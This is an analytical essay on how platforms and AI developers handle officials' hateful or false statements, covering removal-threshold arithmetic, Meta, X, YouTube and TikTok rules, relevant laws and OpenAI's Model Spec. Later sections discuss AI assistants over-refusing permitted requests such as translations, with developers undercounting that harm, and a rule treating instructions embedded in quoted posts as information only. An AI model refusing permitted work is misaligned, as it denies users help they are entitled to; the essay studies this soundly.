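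*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts in a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal in less than nine hours on average prevented roughly 95–100% of the spread, while removal in a day cut the number of people reached and the number of views by only about 60%. The simulation treated illegal posts as no more appealing than others, so delay could matter more for posts with more appeal, such as a minister's inflammatory clip. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, were more optimistic about the most harmful posts, and explained on an LSE blog that acting even after 24 hours could reduce harm.

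If 40% of the harm in the earlier example happens while a post waits for review, the 810 correct removals still allow 324 units of harm, and the total rises from 388 to 712. That is still much better than automatic removal. But 40% is an average, and urgent posts like the false voting date would do more of their harm before review. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases at once and show doubtful posts to fewer people while they check them. In the example, this would cause a small, temporary loss of reach for 1,980 innocent posts.

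If a minister gives the wrong voting date in a clip, the harm ends when the polls close, but the record of what the minister said stays valuable for much longer. The platform could remove the clip before the election and restore it afterwards with a correction. Restoring a post later would not fix a wrongful removal during a campaign, because it would do little to help the candidate after the vote.

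Impersonation weakens the argument for an exception because voters learn nothing about the minister from a fake post. If q is the probability that the post is genuine, its expected public value is qV, and the threshold for removal becomes F/(F + M − qV). Take the illustrative values F = M = 1 and V = 1.2. If the post is certainly genuine, the threshold exceeds 1, so the platform should never remove it. If q is 0.5, the threshold is 0.71. Checking the account is not always enough to establish that a post is genuine, because official accounts can be hacked and a clip shared by someone else may be fabricated. A generous exception also gives impersonators a reason to copy officials, which lowers q.

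### Douek's argument for proportionality and probability

In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that platforms already trade one kind of error against another and should do so openly. She thought that early platforms had treated posts much as American law treats speech, as something that normally overrides other interests, and that two principles had since replaced this approach.

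Proportionality means weighing speech against interests such as safety and privacy, with stronger reasons needed for greater restrictions. Under this approach, putting a post behind a notice needs less justification than removing it, because a notice restricts speech less. Leaving a forbidden post up behind a notice would look like a lack of conviction if the platform treated every post as either allowed or forbidden.

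Douek uses "probability" to mean accepting that a system making millions of decisions will get some wrong, and choosing which errors to prefer. Her example was Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Facebook's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements still got through. She argued that examples of both errors prove little, because there will always be some, and that people should ask how many of each are acceptable. Courts make similar choices when they set a burden of proof.

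Douek declined to propose a mathematical formula for balancing, so the removal rule above isn't hers. She wanted companies to give their reasons and disclose their error rates so that the public could argue with them.

One objection, which Douek traced to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that a right isn't much of a right if other interests can outweigh it. She replied that balancing happens anyway, and that a platform can give free expression as much weight as it likes. This is a good reply to someone who cares greatly about speech, who can set F very high in the formula. But a person who thinks that some posts must never come down, whatever the harm, won't accept any finite value.

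A more difficult objection is that the interests have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek added that platforms have neither the legal doctrine nor the expertise for the task, but she saw no way to avoid it. The problem is serious for V because nobody can measure what an election gains from one more fact about a minister. The formula helps only a little, because reviewers don't need an exact value for a clear violation. They only have to judge whether losing the post would be worse than the harm it would do behind a notice. When the two are close, reasonable people will disagree. Governments are poorly placed to settle the matter because they would have a conflict of interest in valuing their own ministers' posts.

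Douek also worried that companies would use inevitable error as an excuse. Facebook failed to remove a militia's event page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, or 66% of all event reports that day. Error rates are a defence only if outsiders can check them. An average error rate also doesn't show who is affected. The 198 wrongful removals in the earlier example would be much more worrying if most of them affected one opposition party.

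Douek went further in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), arguing that correcting individual errors is not enough and that regulators should look at the decisions companies make earlier, when they design their systems. She told Tech Policy Press that decisions about a particular politician's tweet are important, but that debate gets stuck on them. Kate Klonick, another scholar of platform governance, replied in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that a system is "both the ocean and the wave" and that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not.

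Douek's argument from scale is weakest for officials' posts, because a country has few ministers and a company can review each of their serious violations individually. But software still decides which posts reach the reviewers, and it also handles newspapers' copies of a minister's post and citizens' replies to it, of which there may be thousands. A platform therefore needs to judge ministers' posts carefully, one by one, and to decide what error rates are acceptable for everyone else's.

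### Why an assistant's errors have different costs

The same arithmetic works for assistants if F is the harm done by a needless refusal and M is the harm done by answering when the assistant should have refused. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and refusing an answerable question loses C points. If p is now the probability that the answer is correct, the assistant should answer when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). When a wrong answer loses 5 points, the assistant should be at least 83% confident before answering if needless refusals carry no penalty, but only 50% confident if each one loses 2 points. The model doesn't cover political speech, but it shows how a developer that sets no penalty for needless refusals will get too many of them.

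Developers have reason to underestimate the harm from wrongful refusals. A user who gets a refusal has little reason to appeal, since it takes a few seconds to rephrase the request or try another assistant. No post has disappeared, and nobody else knows. If the assistant writes something hateful, however, the user can publish a screenshot, and journalists may report it. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful refusal (F) and a missed violation (M) each do 1 unit of harm, but the developer counts only a fifth of F. It will refuse whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.17, although the right threshold is 0.5.

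Refusals can do harm that goes unnoticed. A reader who can't get the minister's clip translated may vote without knowing what the minister said. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that a badly worded refusal may make users feel shamed or provoked. A reader who wants to understand an insult to their own religion would have good reason to resent being treated as if they had written it.

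Translating a public statement adds only one reader, so M, the harm from a missed violation, is usually small. With illustrative values of F = 1 for the harm from a wrongful refusal and M = 0.1, the assistant should refuse only if the chance that the request breaks a rule is above 0.91. Even a developer that counted only a fifth of the harm from wrongful refusals would set the threshold at 0.67. A large number of similar requests doesn't change these thresholds if it multiplies both harms equally, just as a minister's reach didn't change the removal threshold.

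The calculation changes if the statement isn't really public. Translating a leaked message that reveals a private person's address could add a lot of harm, as could translating a call to violence for someone who plans to spread it to new readers. A request for new insults in the minister's voice also has a much higher M, because the harmful text wouldn't otherwise exist.

A developer can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals without accepting more harmful answers. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between these two kinds of error across 21 models. Moving one model's threshold still trades one error for the other, but a model that is better at distinguishing a translation from an attack can make fewer of both.

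## Platform rules for officials and newsworthy posts

Meta's and X's written rules show roughly which violations they think public value can outweigh and who has to decide, but neither company publishes a figure for V, the public value lost when a platform removes a real violation. The rules have changed several times since 2016, first in politicians' favour, then against them, and more recently towards leniency for everybody.

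### Meta's newsworthiness allowance

The newsworthiness allowance began as a response to complaints about pictures. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, Facebook vice presidents Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) addressed weeks of criticism that included the "Napalm Girl" affair. They discussed images of nudity and violence that are acceptable in some countries but offensive or illegal in others. They admitted that newsworthiness is "highly subjective", but promised to start "allowing more items that people find newsworthy, significant, or important" (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

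Clegg's announcement in September 2019 reversed the default for politicians' rule-breaking posts, so that reviewers needed a reason to remove one rather than a reason to keep it.

The presumption lasted less than two years. In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and made 19 recommendations, including one to explain the allowance more clearly. Facebook (2021) replied in June that it would stop presuming that politicians' posts were inherently of public interest and would apply the same balancing test to everyone.

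In its reply, Facebook also corrected its earlier statement to the Board that it had never granted Trump an allowance. It had found one while compiling its records, for a video of an August 2019 rally in New Hampshire. Trump had mocked a man's weight there, which broke the rule against bullying private individuals. Facebook kept the video up because the insult was a small part of a long speech, news outlets were sharing the video widely, and the public had an interest in hearing an official who was running for re-election. Facebook made that decision a month before Clegg announced the presumption. Reviewers could evidently favour a politician's post without the presumption, so its removal may have changed fewer decisions than the announcement suggests.

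Meta's current test keeps Clegg's factors, which include elections, wars, press freedom and whether the speech concerns politics or governance. Reviewers also assess whether a post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or voices a view under debate in a political process. Meta doesn't explain which way each factor counts. An election makes the minister's insult both more informative and more dangerous, so two careful reviewers could use the same factor to reach opposite answers.

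The wording on harm is also difficult to apply. Meta says it removes content, even if it is somewhat newsworthy, when leaving it up presents a risk of physical, emotional or financial harm. Almost any hateful insult risks emotional harm, so a reviewer who took this literally would almost never allow one. Presumably reviewers ask whether the harm outweighs the public interest, as Meta says elsewhere on the same page. Facebook said in 2021 that it would treat politicians' posts no differently from anyone else's, but under the current text the speaker "may factor into the balancing test", which isn't quite equal treatment. This is sensible because a minister's office affects both the value and the danger of a post.

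Two of Meta's published examples are posts by officials, both of which Meta allowed. Ukraine's defence ministry shared a video that briefly showed a charred body, and a Brazilian federal deputy criticised the government's neglect of cinema with a film clip that included bare nipples. Neither post insulted anyone, and the only slur in the published examples is in the background of the Colombian news footage. The examples are therefore little help in predicting what Meta would do with the minister's insult.

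An allowance can be "narrow", covering one piece of content, or "scaled", covering something like a phrase wherever it appears. A narrow allowance protects only the post that a person has examined, so the platform may still remove other copies. Software could apply a scaled allowance more easily, but a phrase that is newsworthy in a report may be plain abuse in a message to a stranger.

Facebook said in 2021 that the newsworthiness allowance was the only exception to its rules. Meta now also grants "spirit of the policy" allowances for posts that break the letter of a rule but not its purpose, and it may already have done so in 2021. Meta said in its report on its dealings with the Oversight Board in the second half of 2025 that it was still considering how to share information about these allowances. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the newsworthiness rule how often Meta spares a post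 on other grounds.

### The fact-checking exemption and the changes of January 2025

Meta's separate exemption of politicians from fact-checking survived the end of the presumption, as Media Matters complained that June. The exemption was already more than a year old when Clegg defended it in 2019. It covered only politicians' own claims, so a falsehood they invented got more protection than one they passed along. If a politician shared a link, video or photo that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook planned to show it to fewer people, attach the fact-checkers' information and refuse to run it as an advertisement.

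The exemption from fact-checking also depended on holding or seeking office. Putterman, writing for PolitiFact in May 2021, noted that if Facebook restored Trump's accounts, fact-checkers could rate his posts for the first time, because he was then neither an office holder nor a candidate. A person making the same claim to the same followers could lose the exemption on leaving office and regain it by announcing a campaign. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep a company out of elections, but less sense if the worry is how many people will believe the claim.

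Community Notes, which replaced fact-checking in the United States under the changes of January 2025, has no equivalent exemption for politicians. According to Meta (2026), contributors can submit notes on most public content, including posts by politicians and by Meta's own executives. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other both support it. American politicians can therefore now be corrected, but only if their opponents and some of their usual supporters agree on the note. A note correcting a wrong election date might get that agreement fairly easily, but a note on a misleading claim about immigration probably wouldn't.

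Meta loosened its ordinary rules at the same time. It dropped some restrictions on what users may say about immigration and gender, and Kaplan, by then its head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. The argument for a newsworthiness allowance is much the same, but here Meta changed the rule itself, for everyone. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gave "Black people are more violent than whites" as an example of a comment that could now stay up, according to The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. A politician who makes a statement that the rules no longer prohibit doesn't need an exception, so Meta has no allowance to record.

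The company also said that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. Classifiers may therefore never flag some hateful posts by officials for removal, because they don't screen for that kind of post.

Meta still limits false statements in two ways. It removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, and in its plans for the 2026 American elections it said it would enforce its rules against inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote. The position in Europe is less settled, as Meta (2026) said in a report on the second half of 2025, updated in June 2026, that it was still evaluating how the January announcements affected the practices it had described to the EU.

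### Longer penalties during civil unrest

One of Meta's rules explicitly treats public figures more harshly than other users. *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023) allows suspensions of one month to two years, rather than the ordinary one to 30 days, when a public figure breaks the rules in a way that incites or celebrates ongoing violence. Facebook set out this scale in its reply to the Board in June 2021 and relaunched it as a protocol in January 2023.

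For this rule, Meta defines a "public figure" as a state or national official, a candidate for state or national office, anyone with more than a million followers, or anyone who receives substantial news coverage. A town councillor might not qualify. Meta sets the length of a restriction based on the severity of the violation, the person's record, their influence over the people committing the violence, and the severity of the violence. Sharing a link to a terrorist group's statement after an attack would lead to a restriction of six or 12 months.

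When the suspension ends, experts assess whether the danger has passed, and Meta can extend the suspension if it hasn't. A returning public figure faces heavier penalties for new violations. Meta may also restrict posts that break no rule but contribute to the same kind of risk, by keeping them out of followers' feeds and removing the reshare button. It can apply the same limits to a post that breaks a rule but that the public has an interest in knowing about, leaving it visible on the person's own page. A journalist or voter who looks for the post will still find it, but few others will see it, so these limits reduce reach more than a notice does while preserving access.

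In July 2024 Meta softened the protocol. It said it would periodically review whether the heavier penalties were still appropriate, so that people could hear from political candidates. The factors for choosing a penalty still fit Howard's argument about authority well, because they depend on the speaker's influence over people who are already violent. But they apply only during unrest, so at other times the minister would face the same account penalties as anyone else.

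### X's public-interest exception

Unlike Meta, X built its exception around the speaker. It covers local and national office-holders, candidates, nominees and registered parties, provided they have a high-profile account. When Twitter introduced the notice in June 2019, the account also had to be verified and have more than 100,000 followers. The current rule has no follower minimum, which could help a challenger with a small following but also leaves X to decide what "high profile" means.

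People carry out each of the three steps of the review:

1. X's global enforcement team escalates a post that meets the criteria.
2. The Trust & Safety team studies the local context and the possible harm, and recommends whether the public should keep access.
3. Senior Trust & Safety leaders remove the post or apply the notice.

In 2019 Twitter described a broader deciding group that also included legal, regional and public policy staff. Regional staff might know better how an insult would sound in the minister's country. Public policy staff are a more awkward choice because dealing with governments is part of their job. The Oversight Board raised this concern about Meta when it recommended keeping public policy teams out of decisions about which accounts get extra review.

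How likely a post is to get the notice, which hides it behind a click and limits its spread, depends mainly on which rule it breaks:

| Rule | X's position on an exception |
|---|---|
| Terrorism and violent extremism | X expects no case to qualify. |
| Threats or glorification of violence | Very rare. The link to real violence must be weak, or X must be the only source of the information. |
| False or misleading voting information | Very unlikely, even if the public has a strong interest in knowing that an official posted it. |
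| Private information | Unlikely, but possible if an official threatens to reveal the information and the post doesn't contain it. |
| Suicide and self-harm | Unlikely, apart from some exaggerated political statements. |
| Hateful conduct | More likely, for example if the statement is part of a public debate. |
| Abuse and harassment | More likely, unless the target is a private person and there is no political context. |
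| Graphic media | More likely for a record of an important event, but not for sexual violence or child exploitation. |

In terms of the earlier arithmetic, X has decided in advance that M, the harm of leaving a violation up, nearly always exceeds V for false voting information. For hateful conduct, it leaves the comparison to its staff. This division is mostly sensible, and better than a single allowance for everything an official writes. The result is odd for copyright, because X removes infringing material without considering a notice instead. X could remove the minister's post because an unlicensed pop song was playing behind the insult, even though it would not remove the post for the insult alone.

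X is more likely to keep a post that addresses other officials, has value as a record, makes a larger point about the author's or target's public role, or adds context to events between countries. It is more likely to remove a post that calls for action that could harm a particular person or group, or that could interfere with someone's fundamental rights. In October 2019, Twitter said it would "err on the side of leaving the content up" for world leaders if there was a clear public interest. In the current text, X lists considerations and admits that the decisions can't be simple yes-or-no choices, but does not state a general preference for leaving posts up.

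### YouTube's exceptions for context and public interest

YouTube used to reject special treatment for officials. It said in a September 2020 blog post, *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, that it enforced its rules consistently whatever the speaker's position. A video that would otherwise break the rules could stay up if its context qualified it for an exception YouTube calls EDSA, after the four adjectives in the title. For example, a documentary could include speeches by Nazi leaders if it explained the history and didn't support their views. News broadcasts did not qualify automatically. For hate speech and some other dangerous categories, the context had to be in the video or audio itself, because viewers might not read the description.

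This approach works well for the use and mention problem, which is how to distinguish making a false claim from reporting one. The newspaper could show the minister's clip if the reporter said on screen that the voting date was wrong, but the minister's own upload would not be covered because it includes no correction.

YouTube changed its approach before it changed its public text. The Star's reprint describes training material from December 2024 in which YouTube told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest unless more than half of the content broke the rules, up from a quarter previously. In the same material, YouTube also told them to favour keeping a video when the value of free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to take doubtful cases to their superiors instead of removing them. The company had already begun to permit rule-breaking clips of candidates before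 the 2024 American election. Nicole Bell, a YouTube spokesperson, said that the company updates its guidance as public discussion changes and still aims to prevent "egregious harm".

To illustrate the test, the training material cited a 43-minute video about nominees to Trump's cabinet, which YouTube kept up because it contained only one violation, a slur against a transgender person. In another example, a South Korean commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine about halfway through a discussion lasting more than three hours. Moderators approved that video because most of it concerned the president's impeachment and arrest, and because they thought an execution by guillotine was not feasible.

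The share of a video's running time that breaks the rules is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Under the new limit, that 43-minute video could have included more than 20 minutes of violations. A false voting date takes five seconds to say, so it would take up a tiny fraction of an hour-long campaign rally but most of a short clip, even if the same number of people heard it. The proportion is more useful for judging whether removal would take down a lot of legitimate speech, which was also part of Facebook's reasoning about the New Hampshire rally. It would make sense to use it for that and judge the danger separately.

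YouTube has since put part of this into its public rules. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, reported that in December 2025 the company added public-interest content to several policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation. YouTube's current page on exceptions gives congressional and parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions as examples. The page doesn't include the half-video limit.

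According to the page, a false claim about who may vote is more likely to get an exception if the video also corrects it. YouTube may also make exceptions for campaign speeches, but the page doesn't specify whether those need a correction too. If the minister announces the wrong date at a rally, moderators would have to decide which passage applies.

An earlier version of YouTube's page said "Our content reviewers assess" exceptions case by case, whereas the newer version says only "We assess". This may only be an editing change, but the current wording no longer commits YouTube to having a person make the decision.

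### TikTok's rules for government and politician accounts

Under TikTok's *Accounts and Features* (2024), the company removed violating posts by governments, politicians, parties and news organisations as it would anyone else's, but was slower to ban their accounts. It still banned an account for a single severe violation, such as a threat of violence. For repeated lesser violations, TikTok temporarily hid the account from its followers' feeds and from the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommendations. In limited circumstances, it could also temporarily stop the account from posting.

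TikTok and Meta both say they judge politicians' posts by the ordinary rules, but TikTok softens the penalty for the account, while Meta's protocol for civil unrest lengthens it when there is violence. TikTok's approach fits Howard's view that platforms should act against individual posts and be very reluctant to exclude a politician permanently. Meta's fits the view that a powerful speaker does more damage. The two approaches aren't strictly incompatible, since TikTok also bans politicians for severe violations.

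TikTok has since replaced the 2024 text. New guidelines took effect in September 2025, and Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a tracker of changes to companies' terms, recorded a notice that another set would replace them on 24 September 2026. The 2024 account rules are therefore evidence of TikTok's approach at that time, not of its current rules.

TikTok has been stricter about money. TikTok (2022) announced it would automatically turn off advertising features for politicians' and parties' accounts, and bar them from earning money or raising campaign funds on the platform. TikTok's older *Election integrity* page said the company might leave up newsworthy content it would normally remove, such as scenes of violence at a protest, but not content that incited violence.

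Automation matters more at TikTok because software checks content before it appears. In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), TikTok told the state's attorney general that software automatically removes a post when it is highly confident of a violation, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity and child safety. People review less certain cases, concentrating on subjects that need context, including misinformation and hate speech. The minister's clip would probably fall into that group. If the software did remove it before anyone saw it, though, only the minister's office would know there was a statement to debate.

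### The minister's clip on Meta and X

The written rules are similar enough to trace the clip through both companies:

| Stage | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something detects the clip | A classifier, matching software or a user's report | A classifier or a user's report |
| A person recognises that an exception might apply | A reviewer | The global enforcement team |
| People weigh public interest against harm | The Content Policy team | The Trust & Safety team, then senior leaders |
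| Likely result for the clip as posted | Removal, because of the false voting date | Removal, for the same reason |
| Likely result if the minister reposts only the insult | Uncertain | Quite possibly a notice |

Both companies judge a post as a whole, so they would remove the insult along with the false date, and voters would lose evidence of the minister's views. The newspaper could partly make up for this by sharing only the insult and reporting the rest. This is easier on Meta, where the newspaper's post is eligible for an allowance.

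If the minister trims the clip and posts the insult alone, X's staff would find reasons for and against leaving the post up. The insult is aimed at a minority and not at other officials, but it has obvious value as a record of what a minister said before an election, and it doesn't call on anyone to do anything. X is more willing to use the notice for hateful conduct than for most other violations. Meta's reviewers would first ask whether the insult still breaks a rule after January 2025. They would need to weigh the election against the harm to the minority only if it does.

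In both systems, a person decides whether to grant an exception. The weak point is between the first two rows of the table, where a classifier can delete the clip before anyone considers an exception. Meta's extra review for listed accounts may give the minister some protection, but a citizen who reposts the insult to condemn it probably has none.

### Laws that limit what platforms may do

The companies can change all these rules at any time, and Meta and YouTube loosened theirs within a few weeks of each other. Legislators have tried to make some protection compulsory for candidates in the United States, political debate in Britain and the news media in the European Union.

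Florida went furthest with SB 7072, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2021. The law prohibits large platforms from banning a political candidate for more than 14 days. The fine is $250,000 a day if the candidate is running for statewide office and $25,000 a day otherwise. The law also prohibits platforms from using algorithms to promote or suppress posts by or about a candidate. X's notice would probably break that rule, because it stops the algorithm from recommending a post. Since the rule covers posts *about* candidates, a platform would have to identify the subject of every political post, including the citizen's reply that calls the minister a bigot.

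A federal judge blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect, and an appeals court mostly agreed in 2022. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the law together with a similar one from Texas. It set aside both appeals courts' rulings because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover, such as private messages and online marketplaces. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed according to its standards. That reasoning makes it hard to defend a law that forces Facebook or YouTube to promote candidates' posts equally.

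The ruling returned the case to the lower courts without finally deciding whether Florida's law is constitutional. Meanwhile, it left in place the original judge's order blocking the candidate rules.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a hypothetical platform whose owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" content and let the system decide what counts as hateful. She suggested that it may not be clear in such a case that any person has made an expressive choice for the Constitution to protect. A company that leaves the final decision to senior staff, as X does for officials, is in a stronger position on this point than one that leaves it to a model. The Court didn't decide the question.

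Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 protects "content of democratic importance", whoever posts it. Section 17 requires the largest services to use systems designed to take account of the importance of free expression when they decide what to do with such content. The term covers news publishers' content or users' posts that appear to be specifically intended to contribute to political debate in the United Kingdom. The systems must treat a wide range of political opinions in the same way. A British minister's post could qualify, and so could a citizen's reply, which X's exception does not cover.

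The duty is weak, though, because a platform only has to take democratic importance into account and may then remove the post anyway. The duty also applies only to "Category 1" services, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, must identify in a register. Ofcom had planned to publish that register in the summer of 2025, but a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation delayed it. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025, but Ofcom had still not published the register by the end of that year, so no platform had to comply with section 17.

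In the European Union, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act protects media organisations but not government officials. Since 8 August 2025, it has required very large platforms to let media organisations declare that they are editorially independent, including from governments and political parties, and that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A ministry's press office could not truthfully make this declaration. Before a platform suspends a declared organisation's content or restricts its visibility for breaking the platform's rules, it must explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis.

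This demands more of automated moderation than the British duty does, because the platform must explain a removal before making it. It can't let matching software delete the newspaper's copy of the clip and then correct any mistake on appeal. The software must first check whether the account belongs to a declared media organisation. However, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply to illegal content, or when a platform is acting on its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to protect children or reduce serious risks to society, including risks to elections. A false voting date on the eve of a vote could plausibly count as such a risk, so a platform could argue for removing the newspaper's copy immediately.

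## What assistants' published rules say about officials' statements

A developer that wants people to be able to read officials' hateful or false statements has to let its assistant repeat them. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

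OpenAI's Model Spec has detailed rules on hate, translation and political persuasion. OpenAI (2025) published one edition on 27 October 2025 and reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. Under the 2025 edition, the response to the reader's translation request depends on several clauses that OpenAI wrote mostly to address other problems.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system-level ones. Instructions from developers, the companies that build products on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest because context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

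These levels depend on a person's role in the conversation, not on any office they hold. A minister who opens ChatGPT is a user like anyone else. If someone pastes the minister's post in quotation marks, the post has no authority, and the model should treat any instruction in it, such as "tell everyone to vote on Wednesday", only as information.

None of the clauses on hate, translation, persuasion or objectivity depends on whether the speaker is an official. OpenAI treats public figures differently in its privacy clause, but there the official is the subject of the user's question rather than the speaker.

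### Two ways to get at a hateful statement

A root-level rule on hateful content says the assistant must not generate slurs, insults or dehumanising language about protected groups, including religious ones. The same clause allows references to hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the answer is objective and doesn't endorse or legitimise the hatred. This covers a reader who asks what the minister said about the minority and why people objected. Because the assistant introduces the insult in that case, it also has to provide the framing.

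OpenAI mentions news reporting in the neighbouring clause on violent extremism but not in the clause on hate. "Analytical" probably covers a journalist's request for an account of the minister's remarks. A list of the minister's ten worst insults without analysis would be harder to justify, whoever asked for it.

Under a separate root-level clause, the assistant should comply with limited requests to transform text the user has supplied, even if the output would normally be prohibited. These requests include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. The clause doesn't require critical framing, so the assistant could return only the translated insult.

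It is less clear that the permission extends to hate, because it covers what OpenAI calls "restricted" and "sensitive" content, and the hate clause uses neither word. Neither of OpenAI's two worked examples involves hate. In one, the user wants an English question about where to buy cannabis translated into German, and the other concerns an alumni directory full of telephone numbers.

But the document's structure strongly suggests that hateful content belongs in the "sensitive" category. OpenAI's third category, prohibited content, which the assistant may not even translate, contains only sexual material involving minors. Restricted content, such as weapons instructions, has no exception for educational or historical context, whereas hateful content does. The hate clause also follows the heading for sensitive content, after the clauses on erotica, gore and extremism.

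Alternatively, hateful content may belong to none of the three categories. The ban on hate would then prevail, because the permission overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. Translating the content wouldn't avoid the ban either, since OpenAI treats disallowed content in another language as if the assistant had written it directly. However, this reading fits poorly with OpenAI's reasons for the permission, which include helping with content moderation, where hateful posts are very common. The assistant is therefore very probably allowed to translate the minister's insult, but this is an inference that only a worked example with a politician's statement would confirm or refute.

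### The reason for the permission, and its limits

OpenAI's main reason is that a user who already has the text can do little additional harm with a transformed copy. It adds that many other tools can translate or check spelling.

The argument about access works better for spelling than for translation. A reader who doesn't know the minister's language has the words but can't understand them, and an extremist who wants the insult in a new language may be looking for a new audience. The argument about other tools is stronger, because ordinary translation software would do the same job, but it shows only that a refusal would prevent little harm. The positive reason to translate the minister's words is that voters need to know what politicians say, which OpenAI doesn't mention in this clause.

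The permission has several limits:

- The user must include the text directly. The assistant may not use a link, title or reference to retrieve disallowed content.
- The assistant may not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts. If the transcript breaks off halfway through the insult, it has to stop there too.
- There is no "good cause" exception. A researcher who wants 50 new insults to test a classifier can't get them by explaining why.
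- The permission covers information and not actions, so calling a prohibited action a "translation" doesn't make it acceptable.

The rule about links is hard to defend for a public statement. The assistant translates the minister's words if a reader pastes them, but may not if the reader pastes a link to the post, even though anyone with the link can open it. The rule makes more sense for a bomb-making manual known to the user only by its title. A reader with a link could still ask the assistant to explain the minister's remarks, since that would fall under the exception for critical and educational contexts.

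The item on grammar raises a different problem. The clause appears to let an assistant correct mistakes in a draft of the minister's next insult at the request of the minister's office, which a spellchecker could also do. But the reader's translation is of a statement that is already public, while the corrected draft is about to be made public for the first time. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. Limiting it to published text would, although an assistant often couldn't check whether a text had been published.

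### Objectivity as the default

By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view. What this requires depends on the question:

- **Factual questions:** the assistant relies on evidence from reliable sources.
- **Moral questions:** it generally sets out the context and the main views without taking a side. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, and it should state clearly that they are wrong.

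OpenAI warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. The date of an election is a factual question, so the assistant should just give the correct date. OpenAI's rules on objectivity have no equivalent of Meta's exemption of politicians from fact-checking.

The assistant should, however, avoid subjective terms when discussing whether the minister is fit for office, unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. It might report that an opposition leader called the remark racist without calling it racist itself. Some readers will find this evasive when the insult is blatant. OpenAI admits that the principle may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong, but replies that an assistant's job is to help humanity, "not to shape it".

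Developers and users can replace this default. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that users may not know about the instruction. A political party could presumably build a partisan assistant the same way, subject to OpenAI's policies on deception and campaigning. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't want third parties to add biases or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes how OpenAI tests its models' objectivity with about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

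### Refusal as a way of steering people

OpenAI says that the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts, emphasising some views over others, or refusing to engage with controversial topics. In a separate guideline, OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that it endorses the status quo. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, had already stated that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

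The guideline's main example is a question about Tiananmen Square. Refusing to answer counts as a violation, and so does giving a pleasant account of the square's history that leaves out the 1989 massacre. By the same standard, an assistant that summarised the minister's clip but left out the insult would be steering the reader, even without refusing anything.

The argument is persuasive for Tiananmen, where a government benefits from silence, but less convincing for refusals in general. An assistant that declined every question about every candidate would at least treat them equally, and a developer might reasonably prefer that to giving wrong answers a week before a vote. This policy can still have unequal effects, because an assistant that won't discuss politicians won't correct one who has lied about the voting date.

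Because this is only a guideline, a bank can easily keep its customer-service assistant from discussing politics. Governments can also force omissions through local laws, such as a ban on criticizing ministers. OpenAI then requires the assistant to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself.

### Political persuasion

A root-level rule prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it is for a broad audience. It may not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults. The rule applies to content about any politician or party, and limits a minister's campaign and critics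 equally.

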